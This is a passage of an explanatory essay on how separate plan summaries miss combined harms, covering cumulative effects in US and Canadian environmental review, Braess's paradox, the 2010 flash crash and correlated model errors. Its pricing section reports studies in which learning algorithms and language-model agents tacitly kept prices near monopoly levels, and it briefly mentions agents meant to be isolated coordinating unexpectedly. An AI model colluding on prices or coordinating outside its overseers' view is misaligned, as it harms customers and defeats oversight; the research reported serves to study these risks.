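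The EPA argued that its earlier figures gave the public "a false sense of precision", particularly when it multiplied tons of pollution by a national average, because pollution does more harm near cities. That is a fair objection to a single number, but Resources for the Future replies that the agency had published ranges and tested its assumptions for decades, and that the costs are uncertain too. A reviewer could have seen from a range how unsure the agency was. When costs are given in dollars and pollution in tons, a reviewer who wants a net figure has to guess what the tons are worth or treat them as zero.

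Lee Zeldin, the head of the EPA, said in January that the agency would still consider lives saved when setting limits. Mother Jones' *Trump’s EPA is using this sneaky tactic* (2026), an opinion article, argues that the agency has not done so in its later rules. One of the clearer cases is the repeal of the 2024 limits on mercury and other toxic emissions from power plants. According to National Law Review's *The EPA’s MATS Repeal May Signal a Broader Shift on Ancillary Benefits* (2026), the EPA estimated that the repeal would save $69 million to $78 million a year but put no dollar value on health effects. Health groups and several states have challenged the repeal, but by late June the court had received no significant arguments on the merits.

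### The case for plain totals

Many economists would keep net benefit unweighted because they think fairness should be handled through taxation. A clean-air rule helps everyone in a polluted district, rich or poor, whereas a cash payment can go only to the poor. On this view, regulators should choose the plan with the largest total net benefit and let the legislature redistribute the gains.

The legislature might not make up for these harms through taxes and welfare. Robinson and colleagues note that tax and welfare systems are extremely hard to reform, and that adjusting them after every regulation would be costly. Some losses, such as damage to a child's health, are also hard to make up for with money. *Justifying Redistributive Regulations* adds that Congress often leaves agencies to write the rules of its transfer programmes, including eligibility rules. Those agencies can't leave redistribution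 to the transfer system because they run part of it.

A more serious worry is that officials could manipulate the weights. An official who wanted the milder version of the East Street plan to pass could choose *e* = 1 over *e* = 1.4, or weight only one side. Cecot and colleagues report that in 2020 British officials estimated that a higher minimum wage would cost businesses £1.7 billion. The officials weighted the workers' gain, which brought it to £2 billion, but didn't weight the businesses' costs, although people ultimately bear those too. Fixing *e* in advance, applying it to both sides and printing the unweighted total alongside would prevent most of this. Leaving weights out is also a value judgement, equivalent to choosing *e* = 0.

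None of this justifies keeping the reviewer from knowing who loses. Anyone who wants to compensate the losers through taxation needs to know who they are. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, recommends telling decision-makers plainly "who gets what and who loses what", separately from the net benefit, and leaving the political choice to them.

### What a distribution table adds

For the East Street plan, a table of winners and losers needs only two rows, giving the number of households in each group, their income and what each one gains or loses. A reviewer would see that 400 households each stand to lose half a year's income, and might ask about compensation or a different route. A similar table for a rule that imposes costs on industry would take more research, because someone has to work out how much of those costs will fall on customers, workers and shareholders.

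Tables can also become as hard to read as the full plan. Ten income groups, five regions and four age bands make 200 cells. A short table can hide large losses, because each row is an average. If the city had 50,000 households on $30,000 and put them all in one row, the losses on East Street would appear as $120 per household. A summary therefore also needs a line for the largest loss that any group would suffer, however small the group. For East Street it could read: "400 households on about $30,000 a year lose $15,000 each, with no compensation."

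## Cumulative effects in project-by-project environmental review

A table of winners and losers covers only one plan. If the city later opened nine more streets to lorries at night, each under its own plan, its reviewers could read ten accurate tables, each showing a slight increase in exhaust fumes, and never see a figure for the combined effect on the city's air quality.

Governments have worked on this problem longest in environmental review, the study of a project's effects on its surroundings before officials approve it. In the United States, the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires such a study for major projects that a federal agency carries out, funds or permits. In 1978, federal regulations began requiring these studies to cover cumulative effects, and Canada did the same for its federal assessments in 1995. In both countries, however, officials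 still did most of the work one project at a time.

### How separate reviews miss the total

Suppose a company wants to take water from a river. Its analysts focus their study on the company's own intake and treat other users of the river as background. They use the river's current level, already lowered by earlier projects, as the baseline and predict how much further the new intake will lower it. The change is small, so they call it insignificant. The next company's analysts start from the slightly lower level and reach the same conclusion.

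A project with no significant effect of its own can still contribute to a significant cumulative effect. Duinker and Greig give an example in *The Impotence of Cumulative Effects Assessment in Canada*. Suppose the fish in a stream suffer no detectable harm until projects remove more than 70 percent of its flow. One project would take 40 percent and another 35 percent. An analyst who studied either project alone would correctly find no effect on the fish. Together, the projects would take 75 percent, which would devastate the fish.

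In general, let *x* be the load that existing projects place on a stream, *d* the load that a new project would add, *f* the load from projects still to come, and *T* the level at which serious damage begins. A review of the project in isolation asks whether

*d* > *T*

whereas the fish depend on whether

*x* + *d* + *f* > *T*.

Measuring from present conditions is not a mistake in itself. Duinker and Greig say that a project's impact is properly the difference between a future with it and a future without it, and both futures have to start from the present. The mistake is to judge the importance of *d* by its size, when it depends on how much room *x* has left below *T*. (People also come to regard a degraded river as normal, but an analyst with perfect records of the original river could still make this mistake.)

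In 1966, the economist Alfred Kahn called outcomes of this kind "the tyranny of small decisions". His example was the passenger railway to Ithaca, New York. Travellers decided trip by trip whether to drive, fly or take the train, and too few chose the train to keep it running. Nobody asked them whether they would pay something to have a train on the days when bad weather closed the roads and the airport. The ecologist William Odum applied Kahn's phrase to the environment in 1982. Nearly half the marshland along the coasts of Connecticut and Massachusetts had disappeared between 1950 and 1970. No one had planned to destroy half the marshes, but landowners and officials had done so through hundreds of separate decisions about small tracts.

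Unlike Kahn's travellers, officials who issue permits could in principle add up the effects of their decisions, but they often work for different agencies. *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis* cites an estimate that decisions by more than 400 agencies may affect a single mile of the San Francisco Bay delta. The same difficulty would arise if separate AI agents submitted plans to separate reviewers.

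The 1978 regulations were meant to bring the total into every review and, in effect, required agencies to estimate *x* + *d* + *f*, as far as *f* was foreseeable.

### Surface mines and streams in West Virginia

In *How many mountains can we mine?*, Bernhardt, Lutz and colleagues (2012) estimated a threshold of this kind for coal mining. They mapped the surface mines opened between 1976 and 2005 across 19,581 square kilometres of southern West Virginia, and compared the maps with data on water quality and animal life in 223 streams. Streams contained more dissolved salts and sulphate when mines covered more of their catchment (the land that drains into them).

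The researchers then fitted curves to the data to estimate how much of a catchment could be mined before its stream would probably count as impaired under the state's biological standards. Their estimate was 5.4 percent. The corresponding levels in the water were an electrical conductivity (a measure of dissolved salts) of 308 microsiemens per centimetre and a sulphate concentration of 50 milligrams per litre. Many pollution-sensitive insects and other small invertebrates declined significantly when mines covered as little as 2.2 percent of the catchment.

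By 2005, mines occupied 5 percent of the region, and waste rock had buried 6 percent of its streams. Yet 22 percent of the total stream length drained catchments that were more than 5.4 percent mined. A reviewer who knew only the regional figure of 5 percent could not have calculated this, because it depends on where the mines are. If companies had spread the mines evenly, every catchment would have been 5 percent mined, so every stream would have passed the 2.2 percent level but none the 5.4 percent threshold. If companies had instead mined just over 5.4 percent of as many catchments as possible, the same total area of mines could have put about 93 percent of the region past the threshold.

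These thresholds come from comparing streams, not from an experiment, so other differences between heavily and lightly mined valleys may explain part of the pattern. But the salts and sulphate point to mine runoff as the likely main cause.

Ten companies might apply, one after another, to open mines in the same unmined catchment, with each mine covering 0.6 percent of it.

| Application | Already mined | Mined afterwards | Increase in mined area | Position relative to the thresholds |
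|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0% | 0.6% | – | Below both |
| Second | 0.6% | 1.2% | 100% | Below both |
| Fourth | 1.8% | 2.4% | 33% | Past 2.2%, sensitive animals in decline |
| Ninth | 4.8% | 5.4% | 12.5% | At the limit |
| Tenth | 5.4% | 6.0% | 11% | Past 5.4%, stream probably impaired |

Each company can truthfully report that its mine would take up 0.6 percent of the catchment, about a ninth of the area at which impairment becomes likely. A reviewer who compares each mine with the mining already there will be even less worried, because the relative increase shrinks with every approval and is smallest for the tenth mine, which takes the catchment over the threshold.

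The tenth company could fairly object to taking all the blame, since removing any one of the ten mines would lower the total to 5.4 percent. The tenth matters more than the first only because it came last. Still, a reviewer who keeps a running total can refuse the tenth mine, or the fourth if the aim is to protect the sensitive animals. A reviewer could refuse the first mine for its part in the total only by knowing that nine more were coming.

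### What assessments contain

Many projects never reach a stage of review at which their combined effects would be considered. The clearest example in *Cumulative Environmental Effects and the Tyranny of Small Decisions* (Noble, 2010) is an area of about 1,900 square kilometres of prairie and sand dunes in southwest Saskatchewan, which had roughly 1,500 gas wells and more than 3,000 kilometres of roads and trails. Only five well proposals had gone through a full environmental assessment. All five assessments found no significant environmental impacts, and none discussed cumulative effects.

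Noble explains that officials sort projects by how much harm each seems likely to do alone, and give those that look harmless a brief screening or no assessment. About 99 percent of Canadian federal assessments were screenings. Saskatchewan allowed its highways ministry to widen 110 kilometres of road without an assessment, reasoning that the usual precautions would prevent significant effects. A later study found more than 120 wetlands wholly or partly inside the construction zone and 458 within 500 metres of the highway.

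The United States has a similar division between full environmental impact statements and shorter environmental assessments, which agencies use to decide whether a full statement is necessary. *Introduction to Cumulative Effects Analysis* reports that in a typical year in the 1990s, agencies prepared about 45,000 assessments and 450 full statements. It also describes an audit of 89 assessments from the first half of 1992, of which 35 mentioned cumulative effects and 18 contained some analysis of them.

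More recent reviews mention cumulative effects more often but still seldom explain how they were assessed. Rutherford, Hammond and colleagues (2026), in *Cumulative effects analysis to inform public land management in the United States*, examined reviews by the Bureau of Land Management, which manages much of the federal land in the western states. In decisions from Alaska and Colorado completed before 2020, staff frequently considered cumulative effects but rarely stated their methods, scope or sources. Without that information, a reviewer who reads that cumulative effects will be minor can't tell whether anyone calculated them. Analyses of air quality were consistently more detailed than those of other resources.

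The researchers also studied lawsuits and appeals from 2010 to 2020 and found that challengers mostly complained that an analysis of cumulative effects was missing. These complaints may have encouraged staff to include a section on cumulative effects even if they had no analysis to put in it.

Climate change is an almost purely cumulative effect, since no single project warms the planet measurably. In *Climate consideration in environmental effects analyses on federal public lands*, Whipple, Carter and colleagues (2025) examined a random sample of 130 short assessments that the same bureau completed between 2021 and 2023, and found that 37 percent considered how the project might affect the climate. Some of the other omissions may have been reasonable, because the bureau also approves projects that emit very little, and assessments of oil and gas projects were among those that most often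 considered climate effects.

Leaving out climate change's effects on a project is harder to excuse than leaving out the project's effects on the climate. Only 8 percent of the assessments covered how climate change might affect the project, and only 4 percent of the analyses of individual resources covered how it might affect the resource. Including these effects can change an assessment's conclusion even for a small project. A stream has less water to dilute runoff during a drought, so a mine that would have been harmless in a wet decade might cause harm in a dry one.

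Duinker and Greig, who had worked on cumulative effects in Canada for about two decades, trace such failures to six problems. First, the law places the assessment of cumulative effects within the review of a single project, although the fish or caribou respond to everything people do to them. Second, companies want approval, so they do only as much analysis as approval requires. Third, scientists seldom know where the threshold *T* lies, and a project team has neither the time nor the money to find out.

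Fourth, analysts usually study the project first and then add a token chapter on cumulative effects, even though fish experience all the effects together. Fifth, many practitioners don't understand what a cumulative effect is. Sixth, they neglect *f*, the projects still to come, by looking only a few years ahead or by trying to pick one "most likely" future. This isn't always their fault, because rival companies may keep their plans confidential. Duinker and Greig know of analysts who asked for such plans and couldn't get them.

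They acknowledge that this diagnosis comes from their careers and not from a formal review of documents, but they cite a 2001 study of 12 Canadian assessments that also found weak analysis and follow-up. The American audits are also consistent with the diagnosis.

### US law from 1976 to 2026

Lawyers who want agencies to study cumulative effects often begin with *Kleppe v. Sierra Club*, a 1976 Supreme Court case in which the environmental group sought a single impact statement for coal development across the Northern Great Plains. The court said that agencies should consider related proposals together when they are pending at the same time and would have a combined effect on a region. But it ruled against the Sierra Club because the government had made no proposal for the region as a whole. The government could therefore avoid a regional study by not writing a regional plan.

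The Supreme Court has decided eighteen cases under NEPA, and *Repealing Environmental Law's Magna Carta* (Lazarus, 2025) points out that the environmental plaintiffs lost every one.

The eighteenth was *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, decided in May 2025, which concerned a proposed 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of a basin in Utah. A lower court had faulted the impact statement for not fully examining the extra drilling the railway would encourage and the refining of the oil at its destination. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that an agency must study the effects of "the project at hand" but need not study those of separate projects. It also told judges to defer substantially to agencies on which effects to study. National Law Review's *Recent Years Have Seen Major Shifts to the NEPA Landscape* (2026) quotes the court's description of the law as "a procedural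 cross-check, not a substantive roadblock".

The case concerned the railway's indirect effects, drilling and refining, rather than the harm several small projects might together do to one river. The court's distinction between the project under review and separate projects matters for both kinds of effect.

The federal regulations that required agencies to study cumulative effects have been repealed. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) doesn't mention cumulative effects, so the duty to study them as a distinct category came from early court decisions and these regulations, which the Council on Environmental Quality issued in 1978 under a presidential order. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the council had no power to make binding rules. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the council withdrew its regulations the next month. It made the repeal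 final in January 2026. Agencies now write their own procedures, and National Law Review's *CEQ Formally Repeals NEPA Regulations Leading to a New Look for NEPA* (2026) reports that most have moved the bulk of their requirements into nonbinding guidance.

On 18 June 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which approves interstate gas pipelines, decided that NEPA does not require a separate analysis of cumulative effects. The decision was part of an order allowing a company to send more gas through its pipelines in Pennsylvania and Ohio. Commission staff had already done such an analysis for this project, and the commission agreed with its substance. *FERC slashes cumulative NEPA environmental reviews* (Anchondo and Farah, 2026) quotes the commission's chair, Laura Swett, as saying that the commission would no longer "waste valuable staff and applicant time and money" on such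 work.

Commissioner Chang agreed with the approval but wrote a separate opinion quoting *Kleppe* on cumulative impacts. She said she would continue to judge each project within "the overall condition of the surrounding environment". The majority also allowed for this, saying that other activities nearby may be relevant to understanding a project's own effects. According to National Law Review, the commission has dropped cumulative effects as a separate category but still considers them in practice. The commission's regulations still require applicants for gas projects to identify cumulative effects.

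In the mining example, a reviewer who followed Chang's approach would learn that the tenth mine was about to push a stressed catchment over the limit. The reviewer of the first mine might not learn about the other nine, because they are separate projects. An approach that treats other projects as part of the surroundings works best once those projects exist, when officials have already approved most of the damage.

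Congress may since have weakened the means of enforcing such reviews. Under the 30 September version of a permitting bill, which its sponsors still expected to amend, a court that found a review inadequate could send it back for correction but could not cancel the project's approval in the meantime (National Law Review, *Senate Negotiators Reach Agreement on Permitting Reform Text*, 2026). Bookbinder's memo against the bill, *Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act of 2026* (2026), warned that agencies would then have every reason to put minimal effort into reviews. Congress passed an amended version, which Trump signed on 3 December (White House, *President Trump Signs Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act into Law*, 2026).

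### The case for narrower reviews

Environmental reviews can take so long that they cause harm. Burnside, in *The 2025 to 2026 NEPA reforms and the USFS*, recalls that when he started at the US Forest Service in 1979, staff might assess an oil well in a developed field with a checklist. By 2000, the review of a proposed mine could run to thousands of pages and take decades, and some reviews outlasted the ecological conditions their projects were meant to address. In 2023, Congress limited short assessments to 75 pages and one year, and most full statements to 150 pages and two years, not counting appendices in the page limits.

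Delay also has cumulative effects. Each late power line may keep an old coal plant running a little longer, and a review of the line is unlikely to count the pollution caused by the delay. Democrats who supported the new permitting law made a version of this argument when they said faster approvals would bring more renewable energy, according to CBS News' *House passes permitting reform bill that divided Democrats, sending it to Trump*.

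Burnside's checklist is a weaker example than it looks, though. A developed field already has many wells, so the effect of one more is especially likely to depend on the others.

Another argument for narrowing is that analysts can follow a chain of consequences indefinitely, and each link makes the prediction less reliable. A new railway might encourage drilling, the oil might go to a particular refinery, the refinery might expand as a result, and people living nearby might breathe dirtier air. If each of these four steps had a 70 percent chance of following from the one before, the chance of all four happening would be 24 percent. The agency that approves railways also has no power over refineries.

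This is a reasonable ground for giving distant effects less weight and space, but not for leaving them out, since a 24 percent chance of serious harm is still worth knowing about. It is a much weaker reason not to count the combined effect of similar projects in one place. An assessor can establish that a catchment already has nine mines without a chain of predictions. Future mines are less certain, but a permit application is good evidence that a company intends to build one.

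Swett's complaint about wasted money has merit, because a chapter that declares cumulative effects minor, with no method or sources, costs money to write and gives the reviewer almost no information. Duinker and Greig had similarly criticized existing practice, which they thought did more harm than good because it gave people false confidence that someone was protecting the river. Like Swett, they objected to treating cumulative effects as a separate category. But they wanted the combined load, including that of future projects, to become the main subject of the whole assessment, which the commission's order doesn't require.

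### Regional assessment

If project reviews are the wrong place to assess cumulative effects, governments could assess them for a whole region before companies apply for approval. Duinker and Greig propose that governments study an area with natural boundaries, such as a watershed, compare several possible patterns of development, and state the assumed thresholds openly. Small projects would then need much less analysis. Companies would have to share their plans and help pay for the regional study. Noble argues for a similar system, partly because a single applicant has neither the knowledge nor the authority to manage everyone else's projects.

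This would also address part of the complaint about delay, because analysts would study the river once instead of starting again with every application. It would meet the objection, made by Xuereb (2026) in *The Price of Speed*, that simply narrowing project reviews redistributes the costs of development instead of reducing them. If nobody examines the combined effect of ten mines, the companies save time and the people and wildlife downstream bear the loss.

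The evidence that regional assessment works is limited. Local decisions at the Bureau of Land Management often rely on an earlier analysis of a wider area, and Rutherford and colleagues found that these wider analyses more often stated their methods, scope and sources. That is somewhat encouraging, but it doesn't establish that the wider analyses led to better decisions.

Putting regional plans into effect has been harder. Duinker and Greig describe work on a framework for cumulative effects on the Oak Ridges Moraine, an ecologically sensitive ridge in southern Ontario. Officials never used it to manage those effects, and Duinker and Greig knew of no other comprehensive framework in Canada that had been used that way at the time.

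Many plans for marine protected areas do not mention cumulative effects, even though their purpose is to look after a place rather than to win approval for a project. Murray, Dunham and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding marine protected areas from cumulative effects*, searched 646 such plans from English-speaking countries. Thirty-six percent contained no word that might refer to cumulative effects, not even "combined" or "multiple". This share was highest in Canada, at 65 percent. Another 34 percent of all the plans (219) used an explicit term, but 97 of these did so only once. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that counting words is a crude test, because a manager can consider combined effects without using the term or use the term without acting on it.

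In their review of research on the subject, 30 of the 35 projects that they could break down into steps assessed cumulative effects, but only six included a step for deciding what to do about them. So a region can have a good estimate of the total effect but no one responsible for keeping it below the limit.

The more successful examples start with a binding limit. In 1990, Congress set a national cap on sulphur dioxide from power stations, the main cause of acid rain, at roughly half the 1980 level. Each plant needed a permit for every ton it emitted, and the government issued only as many permits as the cap allowed. Emissions fell below the cap ahead of the 2010 deadline. No official had to decide whether one plant's smoke was significant, because the law already limited the total. Sulphur dioxide was an unusually easy case. The program treated a ton from one plant as equal to a ton from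 another, and monitors in the chimneys could measure emissions directly, whereas no similar device can measure the condition of a marsh or a fish population.

A limit also forces regulators to choose between companies, which they can avoid when they review each mine separately. If West Virginia allowed mines on no more than 2.2 percent of any catchment, there would be room for only three of the ten companies, and regulators would have to refuse the other seven.

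## Plans that are acceptable alone and harmful together

In the mining example, each mine covered 0.6 percent of the catchment whatever the other companies did, so a reviewer with a good map could add up the total. Other plans change one another's effects. A plan may benefit everyone when only one firm carries it out but harm everyone once rivals copy it, and adding up the separate summaries won't reveal that harm.

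The fallacy of composition is the mistake of assuming what is true of each part must be true of the whole. A farmer who grows more wheat usually earns more, but if every farmer grows more, the price falls and they may all earn less. Plan summaries encourage this mistake because they usually compare a future with the plan to a future without it, and assume everyone else acts the same way in both. The assumption can fail even if nobody reacts to the plan, because other planners may have had the same idea.

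Suppose *N* people can each adopt a plan. Let *A*(*m*) be what one person gets from adopting it when *m* others have, and *R*(*m*) what that person gets from refusing. A summary written for one person reports *A*(0) − *R*(0). But *A*(*m*) can exceed *R*(*m*) for every *m*, so that adopting is always the better choice for each person, while *A*(*N* − 1) is less than *R*(0). If everyone adopts the plan, they all end up worse off than if nobody had.

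### A new road that makes every trip longer

The mathematician Dietrich Braess described a case of this kind in 1968. In a common textbook version, 4,000 people drive across a city every morning by one of two routes. The northern route begins on a narrow road, which takes *T*/100 minutes when *T* drivers use it, and continues on a wide road, which always takes 45 minutes. The southern route has a wide road first and a narrow one second. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 20 + 45 = 65 minutes.

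The city then builds a short link that joins the two narrow roads and takes no time to cross. The first driver to use it avoids both wide roads and arrives in 40 minutes, 25 minutes sooner than before. Other drivers notice and do the same. The table shows what happens as they switch, if the rest stay evenly divided between the old routes.

| Drivers using the link | Trip by the link | Trip by an old route | Average trip |
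|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 minutes | 65 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 500 | 45 minutes | 67.5 minutes | 64.7 minutes |
| 1,000 | 50 minutes | 70 minutes | 65 minutes |
| 2,500 | 65 minutes | 77.5 minutes | 69.7 minutes |
| 4,000 | 80 minutes | 85 minutes | 80 minutes |

The link is the faster choice in every row, so a navigation app that recommended it would give each driver correct advice every morning. Once all 4,000 drivers follow the advice, each trip takes 80 minutes instead of 65, and together they lose 1,000 hours a day. No driver can save time by going back to an old route, which would now take 85 minutes.

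The outcome depends on how many people drive. With these roads, the link shortens trips if there are fewer than 3,000 drivers and lengthens them if there are between 3,000 and 9,000. If there are more than 9,000, nobody uses it. A planner who had seen such a link work well in a smaller town could recommend in good faith one that would make a larger town's traffic worse.

People do fall into this trap when money is at stake. In a 2009 laboratory experiment, Rapoport, Kugler and colleagues had participants choose routes repeatedly, with and without added links. Over the rounds, participants moved towards the inferior routes even as their earnings fell sharply.

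### Crowded trades and the 2010 flash crash

Traders can congest a market much as drivers congest a road. Suppose a fund owns 3 million shares in a company, and 10 million of the company's shares trade on a normal day. According to the fund's risk summary, it could sell a million shares a day for three days without disturbing the price. If twenty funds hold the same position and rely on the same calculation, a scare could lead them to offer 20 million shares a day, twice the normal volume. Something like this probably happened in August 2007, when several funds that chose shares by similar statistical methods suffered large losses within days as some of them sold.

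On 6 May 2010, US share indices that were already down about 4 percent fell another 5 or 6 percent within minutes and then rebounded almost as fast. In their joint report that September, the two federal market regulators traced the fall to a mutual fund group that was selling 75,000 stock-index futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a further decline. Its selling program was set to sell at 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

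The 9 percent cap would have been cautious if volume had been a good measure of how many people wanted to buy. But high-frequency traders, firms whose computers hold contracts only briefly, were passing the contracts back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster into a market that had few real buyers. The program finished in about 20 minutes. Earlier that year, the same fund group had taken more than five hours to sell as many contracts, using methods that took account of price and time.

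The exchange where the contracts traded denied that the fund's orders had caused the crash, and US prosecutors later charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with contributing to it by placing orders he intended to cancel. Whatever caused the crash, a description of the selling program alone would have made the program look safe.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Competing sellers would usually earn more if they all kept prices high, but each can gain customers by undercutting the others. Antitrust law forbids them to agree to keep prices high. Pricing algorithms may lead to the same result without an agreement, even though no one at the firms intends it.

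Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated markets in which each firm used Q-learning, a method of learning by trial and error. The algorithm keeps a table of how much long-run profit it expects from each price in each situation, and corrects one entry after every round. In the basic set-up, two sellers chose among 15 prices and could see only the prices from the previous round. The researchers measured the result as

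profit gain = (*π* − *π*ᴺ) / (*π*ᴹ − *π*ᴺ)

where *π* is a firm's average profit after learning, *π*ᴺ its profit under ordinary competition and *π*ᴹ its profit if the firms acted as a monopoly. Across a wide range of settings, the gain was between 70 and 90 percent.

The algorithms had no instruction to collude and could communicate only through prices. They learned to respond to a price cut with cuts of their own for a limited time and then to return gradually to high prices. Calvano and colleagues checked that the high prices didn't just result from a failure to learn. When they removed the algorithms' memory, which made it impossible to punish price cuts, profits came close to the competitive level. When they gave future profits much less weight, the gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent.

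One reason to doubt that this would happen in a real market is that the algorithms needed about 850,000 rounds to settle down at a typical setting, and few firms could afford to price badly for that long. But language models don't need this training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had pairs of agents based on GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds, and repeated this 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. Both sets made long-run profit the top priority, and neither mentioned cooperation or retaliation.

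Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. One set reminded the agents that a lower price usually sells more, and it led to lower prices than the other. The other repeated the importance of profit, and the two firms' combined profits came close to a monopoly's. The researchers went back to particular rounds and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war, which made the agent set higher prices. Their August 2026 revision reports that the main results also hold for GPT-5.2, a newer model. A reviewer approving either set of instructions would have seen an ordinary request to make money, and could hardly have guessed which would cost customers more.

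These results come from matched pairs of agents. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied the agents in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. They instructed the agents they call patient to maximize profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient agent and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
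| Two agents with unequal access to data on rivals' past prices | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning algorithm that is still learning | 8% |
| Two patient agents, one based on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Differences between sellers usually weakened the effect, and it almost vanished with five sellers. But the pattern is too complicated to give a reviewer a reliable rule. Three sellers charged more, relative to competitive prices, than two did, and a difference in model size barely mattered because the smaller model followed the larger one's lead.

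Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested agents in a market where high prices should be harder to sustain, because the goods are identical and every buyer goes to the cheaper seller. Agents that set a price every round and saw the full history, including the rival's prices, still kept prices high. Agents that worked from summaries of past results and revised their pricing every 25 or 50 rounds moved their prices towards the competitive level. In a separate set of tests, hiding the rival's prices and replacing the full history with a summary lowered prices more than any other single change. The researchers conclude that auditors need to examine how a firm deploys an agent, as well as the agent's instructions and underlying model.

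One of their demonstrations set a language-model agent against a pricing rule that raised the price by one step after a sale and lowered it by one step after no sale. No reviewer would find that rule suspicious. From the third round, the agent matched the rule's price, so the two split the customers. This counted as a sale under the rule, and both prices went up a step. They reached the maximum in round 21 and stayed there. This was a single run, and the agent did less well against some other algorithms, but it shows how two harmless-looking plans can together leave buyers paying the maximum price.

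The best field evidence comes from German petrol stations, where pricing software became widely available in 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2024) found that in markets with two or three stations, margins rose only if all of them adopted the software. An earlier version of the study put the increase at 28 percent in two-station markets where both had adopted it, and found no change where only one had. A study of the first station to install the software would therefore have found, correctly, that it did no harm. The researchers had to infer which stations had adopted the software from sudden changes in the stations' pricing, so the figures are less certain than those from a simulation.

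People can also disrupt the pattern. In *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025), participants could choose whether to let an algorithm set their prices. In one version of the experiment, prices were higher at first but fell in later rounds as people overrode the algorithm or undercut it, which discouraged others from using it. Firms that trust their software, or expect it to keep prices high, may interfere less.

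### When everyone relies on the same model

Suppose ten employers each use software that wrongly rejects 10 percent of qualified applicants. If the ten programs make their mistakes independently, a qualified person who applies to all ten has a one-in-ten-billion chance of being rejected by every one. If all ten employers use the same program and it makes the same decision about the same person each time, the chance is one in ten.

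In either case, 100,000 such applicants would receive about 100,000 wrongful rejections. With independent programs, the rejections would be spread so widely that almost everyone would get past at least one filter. With the shared program, the same 10,000 people would receive all of them, ten each. Each employer's summary would show a 10 percent error rate in both cases, and so would a summary combining all ten.

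Buying models from different suppliers might not help much. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On a question with four options, models that guessed at random among the wrong ones would agree a third of the time. More accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

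Sharing a model can cause harm even when the model is better than the alternatives. In 2021, Kleinberg and Raghavan showed mathematically that an algorithm can be more accurate than human judgement for any one firm and still lower the average quality of the people hired when all firms use it. After one firm hires its favourite candidate, a rival that judges candidates independently adds new information about those who remain, whereas a rival with the same ranking takes the next name on the list. They compare this to Braess's paradox because each firm makes the sensible choice but the firms do worse as a group.

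### What researchers have observed in AI agents

Much recent writing on interacting AI agents is about harms that nobody has yet seen. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes what could go wrong if agents ran an electricity grid or a welfare system. Trading agents on the grid might all buy or sell at once, or keep prices high without any agreement to do so. Welfare agents might gradually come to give people something like a social score, although no one had designed one. The researchers based these scenarios on earlier studies and their own reasoning, so the scenarios help in deciding what to look for but not in estimating how often such harms will happen.

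Hacker and colleagues also rely on conceptual and legal analysis. They warn that several models could fail at once, for instance if institutions use models trained on similar data and then trade in the same direction during a crisis. The flash crash makes such a failure plausible, but it involved simpler programs.

The evidence on pricing is stronger because several teams have produced high prices in simulated markets and others have looked for them at real petrol stations. Other kinds of coordination have also turned up, as in a 2026 evaluation where AI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another coordinated in ways the test's designers had not foreseen. Darius and colleagues argue that someone has to assess the system itself, because a good effect from each component doesn't guarantee a good effect from the system. Their argument applies to all these cases.

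### Benefits that shrink on the way to the result

A summary can exaggerate benefits for the same reason that it misses harm. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), a study of more than 100,000 software developers, compared those who adopted AI coding tools with similar developers a year earlier. Developers who used the full range of tools, including agents that work unsupervised, made 180 percent more commits (saved sets of changes to a program), but they worked on only 50 percent more projects and released only 30 percent more finished versions. A summary that reported only the increase in commits would have been accurate, but it would have suggested six times the real gain in releases.

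The researchers think that people are the bottleneck, since someone still has to review the code and decide when to release it. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI output and human effort, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. This is low. If *x* is the amount of code, *h* is the human effort spent on it, and the two start at 1 with equal weight, a standard formula with that elasticity gives

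output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3).

Doubling the code while human effort stays the same would raise output by 21 percent, and an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26 percent. The equal weights are illustrative, but any summary that multiplied the gain in coding by the number of developers would be badly wrong.

Demirer and colleagues found a similar gap at a later stage, between the release of apps and their use. The number of new apps rose in most of the four app marketplaces they examined, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise in any of them. Each developer's plan may have assumed an audience that the others were also counting on. The new apps may also be worse, or people may need more time to find them, and the data aren't enough to separate these explanations. The study covers public code and consumer apps but omits most software that companies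 write for their own use, where reviewers may be more or less of a constraint.

### Testing plans against copies

A reviewer could ask what would happen if everyone able to copy a plan did so. For an AI agent's plan, someone could run a simulation with one copy, then with many, and put both results in the summary. Such a test would have revealed the problem with the road link, and it might have revealed the one with the petrol stations. A firm can also test its own plan this way without telling its rivals anything.

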